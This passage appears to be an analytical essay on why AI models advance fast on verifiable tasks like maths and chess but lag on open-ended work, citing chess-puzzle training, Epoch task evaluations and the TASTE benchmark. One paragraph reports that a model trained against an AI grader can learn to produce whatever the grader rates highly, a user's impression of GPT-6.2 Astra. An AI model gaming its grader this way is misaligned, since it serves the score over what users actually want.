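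Tang and colleagues measured the effects of imitation and reinforcement learning separately. Stockfish solved about 40,000 puzzles, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash explained each solution as if it had not been given the answer. The researchers then trained a model with 4 billion parameters, which could solve almost no puzzles, to imitate these explanations. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on other puzzles, rewarding it only for finding Stockfish's move.

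| Puzzles | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 51% | 65% |
| Intermediate | 30% | 39% |
| Advanced | 30% | 39% |
| Expert | 26% | 22% |
| Sorted by theme | 46.2% | 53.6% |
| All 900 | 40.9% | 48.1% |

Imitation accounts for about 85% of the final score, and the model needed it before rewards could have any effect. Reinforcement learning helped everywhere except on the hardest puzzles, where the model solved four fewer out of 100. Such a small drop could be chance, but it would be expected if rewards mainly make a model more reliable at what it can already do.

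Tang and colleagues stress that the student outperformed its teacher, Gemini 3 Flash, which solves only 40.8% of the puzzles by itself. But the explanations contained Stockfish's solutions, so Stockfish was also a demonstrator, and the student is far weaker than Stockfish.

The best general models in the same test were GPT-5, with 76.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro, with 75.4%, but on expert puzzles they scored only 31% and 44%. Both date from 2025, and newer models are probably better. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in another strategy game, *Slay the Spire*, the best models went from struggling to win to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty within six months.

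These scores are still surprising, because models of the same year had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a program can check a chess move at least as easily as a mathematical proof. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the training text, since worked solutions to mathematical problems are abundant online, while chess analysis rarely includes the reasoning. If they are right, reinforcement learning needs more than checkable answers, and it works best where people have already written down how they think.

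### Work that no program can grade

Most work can't be checked against an answer key. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on 11 tasks from their own research organization, including designing graphics and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they apply to people. In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

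*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stay with their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. But if the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's leading model gained 17 points on open-ended work in a month.

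Judging research seems harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Wang (2026) repeated the test in November, and two newer models scored near 50% while one scored below it. With so few pairs, luck can easily move a score by five points, but the results show no sign of the progress seen in mathematics.

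Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. An obvious explanation is that developers can reward a model for valid proofs millions of times but can't do the same for wise choices of research project. Epoch AI likewise warns, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks that are harder to verify.

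When developers do train on open-ended tasks, they often have another model grade the answers, and the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very good at producing such answers and able to solve extremely hard problems, but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, though he reports that most feedback has been negative.

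Wen and colleagues' work on research ideas is stronger evidence. GPT-4.1 showed much better research judgment, at least of a narrow kind, after learning from a record of past results.

The training signal only partly explains how well models perform. General models lagged at chess even though it has a perfect training signal. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running models. Code is easier to test than most work, so the difficulty of those tasks must matter too. Models also do some open-ended work well. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick asked Fable 5.2 for something impressive to show his readers and judged the resulting short film to be at the level of a human expert working in code alone.

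Some of the gap may come from missing context rather than missing skill. Lee observes that real tasks are often connected to other tasks and people, that their goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A new employee would also struggle with some of this. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the mathematical results are successes picked from an unknown number of attempts, while Epoch's averages include every failure.

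A checker also helps after training. Claude could discard 650 failed ideas about the Riemann hypothesis because it could check whether they worked. With a reliable checker, a 2% chance of success per try becomes an 87% chance over 100 tries. Without one, the model has no good way to choose among its 100 answers, and a model that rates its own work above better work by people will choose badly. To tell poor judgment from a lack of ability, researchers could have a model attempt one of Epoch's tasks 100 times and ask experienced staff to pick the best result. If that result met the employee standard, the model would mainly need better judgment of its own work. If all 100 fell short in the same way, choosing among them wouldn't help.
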